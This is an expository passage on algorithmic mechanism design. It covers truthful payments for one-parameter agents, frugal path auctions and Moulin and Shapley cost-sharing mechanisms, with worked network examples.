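Suppose each unit of flow now costs an edge's owner an amount t, perhaps for pumping and wear, and only the owner knows t. The organiser buys the owners' services and asks each owner for its cost per unit. An owner can report any number, and nobody can check it. In *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001), Archer and Tardos worked out which rules for assigning work an organiser can make truthful, and what it must then pay the owners.

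In their model, an owner who bids b gets a load w(b) and a payment P(b), which may both also depend on the others' bids. The owner's profit is P(b) − t·w(b). The load can be the flow over a pipe, the work on a machine, or 1 for a contractor who gets a job and 0 for one who doesn't. DSIC has to hold whatever the others bid, so we can fix their bids and look at one owner at a time.

### The load must never rise with the bid

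Suppose that a rule gives an owner more work for a higher bid, so that w(y) = w(x) + Δ for some bids x < y and some positive Δ. An owner whose true cost is y would save yΔ by bidding x, so the payment for bidding y must be larger by at least yΔ to keep that owner truthful. An owner whose true cost is x would incur xΔ in extra costs by bidding y, so the payment can be larger by at most xΔ. Since x < y, no payment can satisfy both conditions, and a truthful rule therefore never gives an owner more work for a higher bid. Archer and Tardos draw the two amounts as rectangles of the same height and different widths.

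One common and sensible rule for scheduling jobs on machines fails this test. It takes the jobs from largest to smallest and gives each to the machine that would finish it first. If two machines have almost equal speeds and the jobs have sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1, the faster machine gets the first job and the slower one gets the other two, which total 2.2. The owner of the faster machine could get more work by claiming that it is slightly slower than the other one, so no payments can make this rule truthful.

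In many network problems, an owner who raises its bid never gets more flow. This holds, for example, when the capacities are public and the organiser sends a fixed amount of flow at the lowest total reported cost. *Mechanisms for Discrete Optimization with Rational Agents* (Archer, 2004) shows this for a general class of problems.

### The payment formula

If the load never rises with the bid, truthful payments exist, and they all have the form

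P(b) = h + b·w(b) − ∫₀ᵇ w(u) du,

where h is a constant that may depend on the others' bids but not on the owner's own.

To see that these payments are truthful, suppose an owner with true cost t bids x > t. Compared with bidding t, this lowers its profit by

∫ₜˣ w(u) du − (x − t)·w(x).

The integral is the area under the load curve between t and x, and the second term is the area of a rectangle of height w(x) over the same interval. The curve never rises, so it is at least w(x) throughout the interval. The rectangle fits under the curve, and the owner can't gain. If the owner bids x < t instead, the rectangle covers the curve and the loss is the area between them.

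No other payments satisfy DSIC. For two bids x < y, DSIC requires the payment to fall by at least x·[w(x) − w(y)] and at most y·[w(x) − w(y)] as the bid rises from x to y. If we split the interval from x to y into short steps and add up these limits over all the steps, the upper and lower totals differ by at most the length of the longest step times the total fall in the load. This difference goes to zero as the steps get shorter, so DSIC determines the fall in payment between any two bids, and the organiser can choose only h.

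Archer and Tardos use calculus only to motivate the formula. If P and w are smooth, a truthful bid can be best only if P′(t) = t·w′(t), and integrating by parts gives the formula. The area argument doesn't need smoothness, which matters on networks because loads there often jump.

For example, suppose two units must travel from the source to a middle node over three parallel edges with public capacities. Owner 1's edge can carry both units. The second edge can carry one unit, and its owner bids 3 per unit. The third can carry two, and its owner bids 6 per unit. Owner 1 carries both units if it bids less than 3, one unit if it bids between 3 and 6, and nothing if it bids more. If we choose h = 9, so that an owner with no load gets no payment, the formula gives the following results.

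| Owner 1 bids | Load | Payment | Profit if t = 1 | Profit if t = 4 | Profit if t = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Above 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each profit column, profit is highest in the row that contains the true cost. The payment of 9 is the sum of 3 and 6, the bids at which owner 1 would lose one unit and then the other.

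The formula assumes that an owner's cost is proportional to its private number t. Andelman and Mansour, in *A Sufficient Condition for Truthfulness with Single Parameter Agents*, extend it to costs that depend on t in other ways. They replace the load with the rate at which the owner's cost grows with t and give a condition on this rate that guarantees truthful payments. The condition isn't always necessary, but when cost is proportional to t, it becomes the requirement that the load never rise.

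### Guaranteeing that owners don't lose

Under the payment formula, a truthful owner's profit is

h − ∫₀ᵗ w(u) du,

which falls as t rises. To protect every truthful owner from a loss, h has to be at least as large as the whole area under the load curve, from a bid of zero to infinity. The organiser can therefore guarantee participation exactly when this area is finite. The cheapest way to do so is to set h equal to the area, which gives

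P(b) = b·w(b) + ∫_b^∞ w(u) du.

The first term repays the owner's reported cost. The second, the area to the right of the bid, is a truthful owner's profit. Since this profit is never negative, the mechanism is ex post individually rational when the owner's outside payoff is zero. An owner who could earn money elsewhere might still refuse to take part.

The second-price procurement auction is a special case. If three contractors bid 5, 7 and 9 for a job, the lowest bidder would have a load of 1 at any bid below 7 and 0 at any bid above it. It gets its bid of 5 plus the area under its load curve between 5 and 7, which is 2, for a total of 7, the second-lowest bid. Whenever the load is all or nothing, a winner's payment is the highest bid at which it would still have won. Threshold prices for users use the same idea.

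The area can be infinite if an owner has a monopoly. If owner 1's edge were the only way to reach the middle node and the organiser had to move two units, the load would stay at 2 however high the bid. The area can also be infinite under competition if the load falls too slowly as the bid rises. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) studies a rule that splits work among bidders in proportion to cost raised to the power −α, so that the buyer doesn't depend on one supplier. With two bidders, α = 1 and a rival cost of 1, a bidder's share is 1/(1 + b), and the area under this curve is infinite. If α = 2, the share falls fast enough to make the area finite, and a bidder with a cost of 1 does half the work for a payment of about 1.29. The paper suggests setting a maximum bid and giving work only to the lowest few bidders. With α = 1 and a maximum bid of 10, the buyer would pay about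 2.20 for half the work.

### Maximum flow with a cost of congestion

Archer and Tardos also apply the theory to owners with private capacities. They assume that carrying f units over an edge of capacity c costs its owner f/c, so the cost depends on how congested the edge is. The owner's private number is then t = 1/c and the load is the flow f, so announcing a small capacity amounts to making a high bid.

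A truthful rule must never send more flow over an edge because its owner announced less capacity. A network often has many maximum flows, and a small change in one capacity could make the organiser's algorithm switch between them, which might break this condition. Archer and Tardos solve this by numbering the edges and choosing, among all maximum flows, those that send the least over edge 1, then among those the ones that send the least over edge 2, and so on. The flow on an edge then rises with its announced capacity up to some level and stays there, so payments exist that make the rule truthful.

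But the organiser can't guarantee that owners will avoid a loss, even on a network with a single edge from source to sink. At a bid of u, the announced capacity is 1/u and the maximum flow fills the edge, so the load is 1/u. The area under this curve to the right of any bid is infinite. (The area between zero and any bid is infinite too, so the integral in the payment formula has to start from some positive bid, which changes only the constant.)

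The truthful payments for this edge are k + ln ĉ, where ĉ is the announced capacity and k is any constant. A full edge costs its owner 1 whatever its capacity, so a truthful owner makes a profit of k + ln c − 1, where c is the true capacity. However large k is, this is negative if the capacity is small enough. With k = 3, for example, owners of edges with a capacity below about 0.14 lose money. The payment must rise by ln 2 each time the capacity doubles, and a small enough capacity can take any number of doublings to reach 2, so ensuring that every owner breaks even would require an infinite payment for an edge of capacity 2.

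Archer proved that no truthful mechanism that always finds the true maximum flow can guarantee participation, whichever maximum flow it chooses. If the owner of an edge in a minimum cut announces less capacity, the edge is still in a minimum cut, so every maximum flow fills it. Its load is therefore again 1/u at every lower capacity.

The solution is to ignore very small edges. If the organiser ignores capacities below 0.1, the load drops to zero at bids above 10. An edge of capacity 2 corresponds to a bid of 0.5, so its owner gets

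0.5 × 2 + ∫ du/u from 0.5 to 10 = 1 + ln 20,

or about 4.0, against a cost of 1. With a cut-off of 0.001, the owner gets about 8.6 for the same work. On a network with m edges, a cut-off of ε/m reduces the flow by at most ε, because the ignored edges have a total capacity of at most ε. The organiser can therefore get as close to the maximum flow as it likes, but it has to pay the larger edges more for the sake of small ones that may not even exist.

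These payments also remove the incentive to exaggerate capacity, whereas the Shapley and minimal-cut mechanisms rely on tests to prevent exaggeration. With the cut-off at 0.1, the owner of an edge of capacity 2 makes a profit of 3.00 by telling the truth, 2.80 by announcing a capacity of 1 and 2.69 by announcing 4. Announcing 4 raises the payment to the owner by 0.69, but the edge then has to carry twice as much flow, which costs the owner an extra 1. This works only if an overloaded edge can still carry the flow at a higher cost, which is more plausible for a congested data link than for a pipe that would burst.

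When carrying flow was free, the payments came from dividing the revenue, but that isn't possible here. In the four-edge network with unit capacities and a cut-off of 0.1, each owner gets 1 + ln 10, so the organiser pays 13.2 in total to move two units. If each unit of flow still earned 1, the revenue of 2 wouldn't cover even the owners' total costs of 4, so the organiser would need another source of money and another reason to want the maximum flow.

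### Paying for a path

Overpayment has received the most attention in path auctions, where a buyer needs a single path from source to sink and each edge's owner has a private cost of letting the buyer use it. The standard truthful solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the path with the lowest total bid and pays each chosen edge's owner the highest bid at which the edge would still have been chosen.

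Suppose a buyer can choose between two separate routes of four edges, and each edge has a different owner. On the first route, every edge costs 1, for a total of 4. On the second, the edges cost 1, 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 6. VCG chooses the first route. Each owner on it could have bid up to 3 before the second route became cheaper, so the buyer pays 4 × 3 = 12, which is three times the cost of the first route and twice the cost of the second. If a single firm owned the first route, the buyer would pay it only 6. With separate owners, the buyer pays each one the difference of 2 on top of its cost, because the route needs every edge. In general, if the chosen route has k edges and costs L, and the other route costs L(1 + ε), VCG pays L(1 + kε).

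*Frugal path mechanisms* (2002), also by Archer and Tardos, asks whether another truthful rule could avoid such payments, for example by favouring routes with fewer edges. They require four properties that they think any reasonable rule should have:

- A path wins if all its edges bid low enough.
- An edge can make sure that it loses by bidding high enough.
- A winning path still wins if edges outside it raise their bids.
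- If two paths are tied, a small change in a bid on either one breaks the tie.

If a network has an edge from source to sink, or three source-to-sink paths that share no intermediate nodes, every truthful rule with these properties pays at least L(1 + kε) for some costs.

The proof relies mostly on the third property, which a buyer might be willing to give up. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz showed in *Frugality in Path Auctions* that this would gain the buyer little. They assume only that the rule is truthful, that owners never lose by taking part, and that the network has two separate routes. For some costs, the buyer must pay at least the cost of the cheaper route plus k/2 times the difference in cost between the routes, where k is the number of edges on the route with fewer edges.

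Their proof is easy to follow on the two four-edge routes. Suppose one edge on each route bids 3 and every other edge bids 1. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose the two high bidders, and each time one of them is on the losing route. Since there are only eight edges, at least one edge must be the losing high bidder in two or more cases. Suppose this edge is on the second route. If it still bids 3 and all other edges bid 1, the first route wins, because it won even when one of its own edges bid 3. At least two edges on the first route could individually raise their bids to 3 and still win, so each must be paid at least 3. The other two must each be paid at least 1. The buyer therefore pays at least 8 for a route that costs 4, although the other route costs only 6.

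VCG pays 12 here, and the four properties raise the lower bound to 12 as well. On the networks that Archer and Tardos cover, a rule with these properties must score each path using only that path's bids and choose the path with the lowest score. The raised edge that gives its route the worst score can then at best tie in each of its four contests, so each of the four edges on the other route can demand 3.

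These are worst cases, and typical payments may be much lower. Archer describes an experiment in which Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues computed VCG payments on a map of 5,773 networks that make up part of the internet. They assumed that carrying traffic cost each network 1, and found an average payment of 1.44. Archer suspects that this figure is too low, because when all costs are equal, an alternative path often costs the same as the chosen one and many owners get no premium. Any variation in costs would give them one.

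A buyer who knows how likely different costs are can design the auction to minimize its expected payment. Elkind and colleagues found the rule that does this. Under some natural distributions, the buyer pays at most a logarithmic factor more than the actual cost with this rule, compared with about √n times the cost under VCG. But the rule is also truthful in dominant strategies, so the worst-case lower bound still applies to it.

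### Buying more cheaply

How much the buyer overpays depends heavily on the layout of the network. Suppose edges 1 to 4 of the four-edge network cost 1, 3, 2 and 4. Buying a path then amounts to running two second-price auctions, one on each side of the middle node. The buyer pays 3 for edge 1 and 4 for edge 3, a total of 7, which is also the cost of using edges 2 and 4. If the middle node is split in two, so that edge 1 leads only to edge 3 and edge 2 only to edge 4, the owner of edge 1 could bid up to 5 and still win, and the owner of edge 3 up to 6, so the buyer pays 11. The buyer pays 4 less with the shared middle node because a single rival edge can replace each winner.

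In *Beyond VCG*, Karlin, Kempe and Tamir therefore judge a mechanism separately on each network. Their benchmark is roughly the least that the buyer would pay in equilibrium if it chose the cheapest path and paid the winners what they bid. When the routes are separate, this equals the cost of the second-cheapest route. They proved that VCG never pays more than the benchmark when the buyer wants a spanning tree (a set of edges that connects every node without a loop) and no edge is indispensable. One edge can always replace another in a spanning tree, much as at the junction.

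For paths, Karlin and colleagues propose a "√-mechanism". In the simplest case of two separate routes, it multiplies each route's total bid by the square root of its number of edges and chooses the route with the lower result. Suppose a route with nine edges costs nothing to use and its rival is a single edge that costs 10. Under VCG, each of the nine edges could bid up to 10 and still win, so the buyer pays 90 in total. Under the √-mechanism, each could bid only up to 10/3, so the buyer pays 30. However, the √-mechanism sometimes picks the more expensive route. If the nine edges cost 5 in total, for example, it would pick the single edge. It can also pay more than VCG when the single edge wins. Karlin and colleagues proved that the mechanism's worst overpayment is within a constant factor of the best possible on every network, while VCG's can be worse by a factor that grows like √n.

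Kempe, Salek and Moore, in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts*, extend this approach to buyers who need several paths. To buy k paths with no edge in common, their mechanism first finds the cheapest k + 1 such paths and discards every other edge. It then rescales the remaining bids, using weights that depend only on which edges compete with each other, and buys the cheapest k paths at the rescaled bids. Discarding edges reduces competition, but the worst overpayment is still at most 2(k + 1) times that of the best truthful mechanism for the same network. For a buyer who wants a cut, the mechanism first keeps the cheapest set of edges that includes at least two from every path, and the factor is 4.

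Predictions of the owners' costs can also reduce what the buyer pays. The mechanism in *Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2022) favours the path with the lowest predicted cost, as long as each edge on it bids less than γ times its predicted cost. An edge that bids more makes its path much less competitive, which limits how much most edges can demand. If γ = 2 and every prediction is within a factor of 2 of the true cost, the buyer pays at most six times the cost of the second-cheapest path, however many edges the winning path has. If any prediction is less accurate than that, the bound rises from six to n²/2 on a network with n edges, much weaker than VCG's bound of roughly n. *Procurement Auctions with Predictions* (Balkanski, DeFilippis and colleagues, 2025) also uses predictions to reduce what a company pays for sites from which to serve its customers.

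The buyer could also give up dominant strategies. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) describes a procurement auction that meets a weaker incentive condition and pays at most twice the cost of the second-best solution, provided each agent is part of some winning group with more than one member. A first-price auction pays the winners what they bid. *First-Price Path Auctions* finds that its equilibrium payments are essentially never higher than VCG's and are often much lower. However, the bidders may not reach an equilibrium if they don't know each other's costs. When the owners of two losing edges on the same path would both have to lower their bids to win, each may wait for the other to go first.

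## Users with private values

Owners sell the use of their edges, while users buy service and usually have to cover its cost between them. The organiser knows the costs and asks every user for a value, then decides whom to serve and what each user pays. Moulin and Shenker expect any reasonable mechanism of this kind to meet three conditions:

- No positive transfers: no charge is negative, so the organiser never pays a user.
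- Voluntary participation: a truthful user never does worse than they would with no service and no charge.
- Consumer sovereignty: every user can guarantee themselves service by reporting a high enough value, whatever the others report.

Users without service pay nothing, because voluntary participation rules out a positive charge and the ban on transfers rules out a negative one. Without consumer sovereignty, an organiser could satisfy DSIC and balance the budget by never building anything.

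### Threshold prices

If the other users' reports are fixed, DSIC requires every report that gets user i service to lead to the same charge, p. Otherwise, there would be two reports, a and b, that both get i service, with b leading to a higher charge, and a user whose true value was b could save money by reporting a. Consumer sovereignty guarantees that at least one report gets i service.

If a truthful user's value is above the price p, the organiser has to serve them, because otherwise they would gain by misreporting to get service at p. If their value is below p, the organiser can't serve them, because they would pay more than the service is worth to them. So p is a threshold price, which can depend only on the other users' reports. A user who reports more than p gets service and pays p, and a user who reports less gets no service and pays nothing.

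Conversely, if the organiser bases each user's price only on the others' reports and serves everyone who reports at least their price, no report can do better than the truth. A truthful user is served exactly when service is worth at least the price to them. A user whose value equals the price gains nothing whether or not they are served.

Threshold prices don't automatically cover the cost. In the water-pipe example, Alice's connection costs 8,000 if she is alone but adds only 2,000 if George has one too. Her price should therefore depend on whether George buys. But whether he buys depends on his price, which should depend on whether Alice buys.

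### Moulin mechanisms

Hervé Moulin found a way to set all the prices together. The organiser first publishes a formula that divides the cost of serving any group S among its members. Let ξᵢ(S) be user i's share, so that the shares of all members add up to C(S). The organiser then collects the reports and follows these steps:

1. Start with the group S of all users.
2. Offer each user i in S service at a charge of ξᵢ(S). A user accepts if their reported value is at least the charge.
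3. If everyone in S accepts, serve S at these charges and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the users who refuse and return to step 2.

The users report only once, and the organiser works out from the reports who would accept each offer. The charges always add up to the cost of serving the final group, so the budget balances.

The mechanism is DSIC if the shares are cross-monotonic, meaning that a user's share never rises when more users get service. To prove this, call a group acceptable if every member's report is at least their share in that group. The organiser never removes a member of an acceptable group T, because while all of T remains in the current group, each member's offer is no higher than their share in T, so they accept. The final group is itself acceptable, so it is the largest acceptable group.

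Suppose user i reports a value high enough to accept any offer. Let F be the final group and p = ξᵢ(F) the charge to i. If i lowers the report but keeps it at p or above, F is still acceptable and no new group becomes acceptable, so i still gets service at p. If i reports less than p, any acceptable group containing i would have to lie inside F, and i's share in it would be at least p. That exceeds i's report, so no such group exists and i gets no service. User i therefore faces a threshold price of p, which depends only on the others' reports.

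The argument fails if shares can fall when someone leaves. Suppose it costs 1 to serve either user alone, but crowding raises the cost of serving both to 4, and the organiser splits the cost equally. Each user values service at 1.5. If both report truthfully, both refuse to pay 2 and neither gets service. If one reports 2 instead, only the other refuses, and the user who misreported gets service for 1.

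### Choosing the shares

When costs are submodular, Shapley shares are cross-monotonic, because enlarging the group can only add users ahead of i in the order of arrival, and this never raises the cost that i adds. This holds for each order separately, so the organiser can again draw a sample of orders in advance, as Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009) suggest in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*.

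Other cross-monotonic formulas give very different charges. Moulin and Shenker mention an egalitarian formula, which for two users splits the cost equally unless one would then pay more than their stand-alone cost. They also discuss ranking users by the strength of their claims, perhaps based on length of membership. The user with the weakest claim pays their stand-alone cost, and every other user pays only what they add to the cost of serving the users ranked below them. In the water-pipe example, the charges for serving both users are as follows.

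| Formula | Alice | George |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Egalitarian | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Alice has the stronger claim | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| George has the stronger claim | 8,000 | 1,000 |

Under any of these formulas, no user i pays more than their stand-alone cost, C({i}), because a user's share is highest when they are served alone, and it then equals that cost. Moulin mechanisms with exact budget balance therefore pass the stand-alone test as well as the weaker test of voluntary participation, and any user who reports a value of at least C({i}) is always served.

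Moulin also proved that his mechanisms are essentially the only ones that balance the budget, satisfy Moulin and Shenker's three conditions and prevent groups from gaining by lying together. Some well-known ways to divide a cost are unsuitable, such as the nucleolus, which isn't cross-monotonic.

### The marginal-cost mechanism

If Alice and George both value water at 10,000, they accept their Shapley shares of 5,000 and 4,000, and the organiser connects them both. But if George values it at only 3,500, he refuses to pay 4,000, so Alice has to pay 8,000 for her own pipe, and the welfare (total value minus total cost) is 2,000. Connecting both would have yielded 13,500 − 9,000 = 4,500. George would have been willing to pay more than the 1,000 that his connection adds to the cost, but his Shapley share is 4,000.

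The marginal-cost mechanism avoids this loss. It is a version of the VCG mechanism from path auctions. Let w(N) be the largest welfare that any group of users could produce according to the reports, and let w(N − i) be the largest welfare without user i. The organiser serves the group that produces w(N), choosing the largest such group if there is a tie. It charges each user i in this group

vᵢ − [w(N) − w(N − i)],

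where vᵢ is the user's reported value. A truthful user therefore gains exactly as much as their presence adds to welfare.

The mechanism is DSIC for the following reason. If the organiser serves a group S, user i's gain is the welfare of S, calculated from i's true value and the others' reports, minus w(N − i). User i's report does not affect w(N − i). If i reports truthfully, the organiser chooses S to maximise this welfare, so no other report can give i a larger gain.

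If both users value water at 10,000, the largest possible welfare is 11,000. It is 3,000 without Alice and 2,000 without George. Alice therefore adds 8,000 to welfare and pays 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000, while George adds 9,000 and pays 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000. The organiser collects only 3,000 for a pipe that costs 9,000. The next table compares the two mechanisms for these values, for the case where George's value is 3,500, and for the water-pipe example's original values of 3,000 and 7,500.

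| Values of Alice and George | Shapley charges | Shapley welfare | Marginal-cost charges | Marginal-cost welfare | Marginal-cost deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 5,000 and 4,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 and 1,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 and 3,500 | Alice alone: 8,000 | 2,000 | 5,500 and 1,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| 3,000 and 7,500 | George alone: 7,000 | 500 | 2,000 and 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

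When costs are submodular, the marginal-cost mechanism never collects more than the cost. If users join one at a time, the amounts they add to the largest possible welfare sum to w(N). With submodular costs, each user adds at least as much by joining last as by joining earlier. Each user's gain under the mechanism equals what they would add by joining last, so the gains sum to at least w(N). Since w(N) is the served users' total value minus the cost, and their gains are that same value minus their charges, the charges can't exceed the cost.

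A cheaper technology can increase the deficit, as Moulin and Shenker point out. Suppose it costs 3 to serve one user, 5 to serve two and 6 to serve three, and all three users value the service highly. Each pays the 1 that they add to the cost, so the organiser is short by 3. If a new technology reduces the cost of serving three users to 5, each pays nothing and the organiser is short by 5. An organiser who has to cover the deficit might therefore reject an improvement that would benefit the users and organiser taken together.

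But the marginal-cost mechanism is easier to run on a large network. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker studied the cost of sending one transmission to many receivers over a tree of links. They showed that the marginal-cost mechanism needs only two messages per link, and gave evidence that the Shapley mechanism's total number of messages must grow quadratically.

### Why efficiency and budget balance conflict

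Any efficient DSIC mechanism in which users without service pay nothing has the same deficit when both values are 10,000. Efficiency determines who gets service for every set of reports, so it also determines the threshold prices. If George's value is 10,000, it is efficient to connect Alice as well when her value is above 2,000 but not when it is below, so her threshold is 2,000. If Alice's value is 10,000, George's threshold is 1,000 for the same reason. The mechanism must therefore charge 2,000 and 1,000, which doesn't cover the cost of 9,000.

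Paying users who don't get service doesn't help either. Suppose Alice received 500 if she reported a low value and got no connection. To keep her truthful at values just above 2,000, the organiser would also have to reduce her charge for a connection by 500, which would increase the deficit. Charging users who don't get service would raise more money but violate voluntary participation. So no mechanism can combine DSIC, voluntary participation, efficiency and budget balance.

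Giving up voluntary participation isn't enough to resolve the conflict. The organiser could then add a fee to each user's threshold price, payable with or without service. Under DSIC, this fee can depend only on the other user's report. Let Alice's fee be a₀ if George reports 0 and a₁ if he reports 10,000, and define George's fees g₀ and g₁ in the same way. If at most one user reports 10,000, the threshold prices already cover the cost exactly, so the fees must cancel:

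a₀ + g₀ = 0, a₀ + g₁ = 0 and a₁ + g₀ = 0.

These equations imply that a₁ + g₁ = 0. But if both report 10,000, the fees must cover the 6,000 deficit, so a₁ + g₁ = 6,000. No fees can satisfy all four equations. Moulin and Shenker credit the general conflict between DSIC, efficiency and budget balance to Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976).

The threshold argument also explains Moulin and Shenker's result that, apart from ties, the marginal-cost mechanism is the only efficient DSIC mechanism that satisfies voluntary participation and never pays users. An organiser who insists on efficiency therefore has no choice about the charges, but can choose from many cross-monotonic formulas if they insist on budget balance instead.

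### The smallest worst-case loss

If nobody outside the network can cover a deficit, the organiser will want a formula that wastes as little welfare as possible. Suppose George's share is g when both users get water, so Alice's is 9,000 − g. There are two bad cases:

- George's value is just below g and Alice's is just below 8,000. George refuses, then Alice refuses to pay for her own pipe. The two values exceed the cost of serving both by almost g − 1,000, which is lost.
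- Alice's value is just below 9,000 − g and George's is just below 7,000. Alice refuses, then George does too, and the loss is almost 7,000 − g.

Raising g increases one loss and reduces the other, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at g = 4,000, George's Shapley share, where the loss is at most 3,000. Under the egalitarian formula, g is 4,500 and the loss can reach almost 3,500.

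Moulin and Shenker proved that this holds for any number of users with submodular costs. Among Moulin mechanisms that balance the budget exactly, the one with Shapley shares has the smallest worst-case loss, and every other formula does strictly worse. Its worst-case loss is

Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × C(S) − C(N),

where the sum runs over all nonempty groups S of the n users. For the water pipe, this is 15,000/2 + 9,000/2 − 9,000 = 3,000. The result gives an organiser a reason to use the Shapley value even without any interest in fairness, although it concerns only the worst case. A formula with a larger worst-case loss could still lose less on average if some values are much more likely than others.

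The largest deficit of the marginal-cost mechanism is the sum of C(N − i) over all users i, minus (n − 1)C(N). In the water-pipe example this is 6,000, twice the largest Shapley loss. With two or three users, the largest Shapley loss never exceeds the largest deficit. With four or more it can, as it does on a tree where a shared link leads to a separate link for each user. Somebody else has to pay the deficit, but users still benefit from the service, whereas nobody receives the welfare lost under the Shapley mechanism. An organiser who can raise outside money cheaply may therefore prefer a large deficit to a smaller loss of welfare.

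### A service with one fixed cost

The loss can be several times the cost when many users share an excludable public good, which costs the same however many of them use it. Suppose a water main costs 1,000 and four households value it at 999, 499, 333 and 249. The Shapley mechanism first offers it to each household for 250, and the last refuses. The price rises to 333.33 and the third refuses, then to 500 and the second refuses, and finally to 1,000 and the first refuses. Nobody gets water, although serving all four would have produced a welfare of 1,080, which is their total value of 2,080 minus the cost.

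With n users, the same pattern of values makes the loss approach Hₙ − 1 times the cost, where

Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

is the nth harmonic number. This grows slowly, roughly like the natural logarithm of n. For 100 users, the loss can reach about 4.2 times the cost. Ranking the users by their claims would be much worse. The user with the weakest claim in the group would have to pay the whole cost, so if all 100 had values just below it, they would refuse one after another. The loss would be almost 99 times the cost.

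The marginal-cost mechanism has the opposite problem here, because it can leave the organiser to pay the entire cost. If two or more users each value the main at more than its full cost, no single user is needed to justify building it, so every threshold price is zero.

### Measuring the loss against the cost

Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite a proof by Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of the possible welfare, such as half, if it must cover the cost without overcharging by more than some fixed factor. Even for very simple costs, every such mechanism sometimes produces no welfare when a positive amount is available. The Shapley mechanism does this when Alice's value is just below 8,000 and George's is just below 4,000.

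Roughgarden and Sundararajan instead compare the lost welfare with the cost of serving the efficient group. They start with no one, add the members of a group S one at a time, and record each user's share when that user joins. The formula is "α-summable" if, for any group and any order, these shares add up to at most α times C(S), the cost of serving S. They proved that a Moulin mechanism that uses an α-summable formula and covers its cost never loses more welfare than α − 1 times the cost of serving the efficient group.

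The proof is shortest when costs are submodular and the budget balances exactly, because the group M that the mechanism serves then always lies inside an efficient group E. In the proof, the members of E join one at a time, first those in M and then the removed users, from the last removed to the first. Each removed user refused an offer when everyone before them in this order was still in the group, so by cross-monotonicity their value is below their joining share. The members of M pay C(M) in total, which is no more than the sum of their joining shares. So the removed users' values plus C(M) are at most αC(E). The welfare loss is this sum minus C(E), which is at most (α − 1)C(E).

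For Shapley shares with submodular costs, the joining shares add up to the same total in every order. In the water-pipe example, they are 8,000 and 4,000 if Alice joins first, and 7,000 and 5,000 if George joins first. Both orders total 12,000, or 4/3 of the 9,000 cost, so the loss is at most a third of the cost, again 3,000.

With more users, averaging over the random orders in which they might join gives a bound. The jth user to join is equally likely to be any of the j users then in the group, so the average payment at that step is 1/j of that group's cost, which is at most C(S)/j. Adding these amounts for a group of k users shows that α is at most Hₖ, which matches the water main example.

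The guarantee is more useful when the efficient welfare is large relative to the cost. If it is ten times the cost and there are 100 users, the Shapley mechanism achieves at least 58% of the efficient welfare. The loss is also smaller when additional users add substantially to the cost. For example, if the cost grows with the square root of the number of users, the loss is at most about equal to the cost, even for very large groups.

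Costs are harder to share when the organiser can choose the cheapest layout for each group, including routes through intermediate points. These "Steiner tree" costs aren't always submodular, and their Shapley shares aren't always cross-monotonic. Jain and Vazirani designed cross-monotonic shares for these costs that collect at least the cost and at most twice the cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan proved that the loss relative to the cost grows at most like the square of log k with these shares. They also showed that no Moulin mechanism that covers the cost and overcharges by at most a constant factor can achieve a slower growth rate.

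An organiser with some outside money can reduce the worst-case loss by charging less than the full cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan analyse this using the "social cost", which is the cost of the service plus the values of everyone who doesn't get it. The efficient group minimises this sum. With 100 users and submodular costs, the ordinary Shapley mechanism guarantees a social cost of at most 5.19 times the minimum. If the organiser divides all the shares by √H₁₀₀, it recovers only 44% of the cost, but the guarantee improves to 3.56. Lowering the charges further can't improve the guarantee indefinitely, because the mechanism would then serve more users whose values don't justify the cost.

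### Other mechanisms that cover the cost

*Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for the excludable public good, the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss of all truthful, deterministic and budget-balanced mechanisms that treat equal users equally. Allowing lotteries, approximate budget balance and different treatment of equal users can together reduce this loss by at most a constant factor. The logarithmic growth of the loss therefore results from requiring truthfulness and covering the cost, not just from the way Moulin mechanisms remove users.

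Another way to cover the cost is to run a VCG mechanism with artificially high costs. Dobzinski and Ovadia, in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, replace C(S) with a "potential" P(S), which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced as another way to define the Shapley value. The potential of the empty group is zero, and for every other group it satisfies

Σ [P(S) − P(S − i)] = C(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S. Each term equals that user's Shapley share. The VCG mechanism charges each user at least the amount that they add to P(S), so the charges always cover the real cost.

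In the water-pipe example, the potential is 8,000 for Alice, 7,000 for George and 12,000 for both. Suppose they value water at 7,500 and 6,000. The mechanism connects both and charges them 6,000 and 4,500, which together are 1,500 more than the pipe costs. If their values are 6,000 and 5,000, it connects nobody, because the values add up to less than the potential of 12,000. The ordinary Shapley mechanism would serve both users in each case and charge them a total of 9,000, the cost of the pipe.

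The potential mechanism is therefore a poor choice for this pipe, but it also works when users choose between combinations of services, such as a pool and a gym. Moulin mechanisms are hard to extend to such choices because each user's private information is then a list of values instead of one number. Dobzinski and Ovadia guarantee a social cost of at most Hₙ times the minimum when costs are submodular, and at most 2Hₙ times the minimum when they are subadditive. In a later generalisation, they achieve a factor of Hₙ + 1 for every cost function, again with charges that cover the cost.

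### When the organiser knows the surplus

Efficiency and budget balance conflict when the organiser knows only what users report about their values. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) asks how much extra information would remove this conflict. In the model, a group chooses between a status quo and other options, and members can compensate each other with money. DSIC, efficiency, participation and budget balance become compatible if the organiser knows the surplus, meaning the largest total gain over the status quo.

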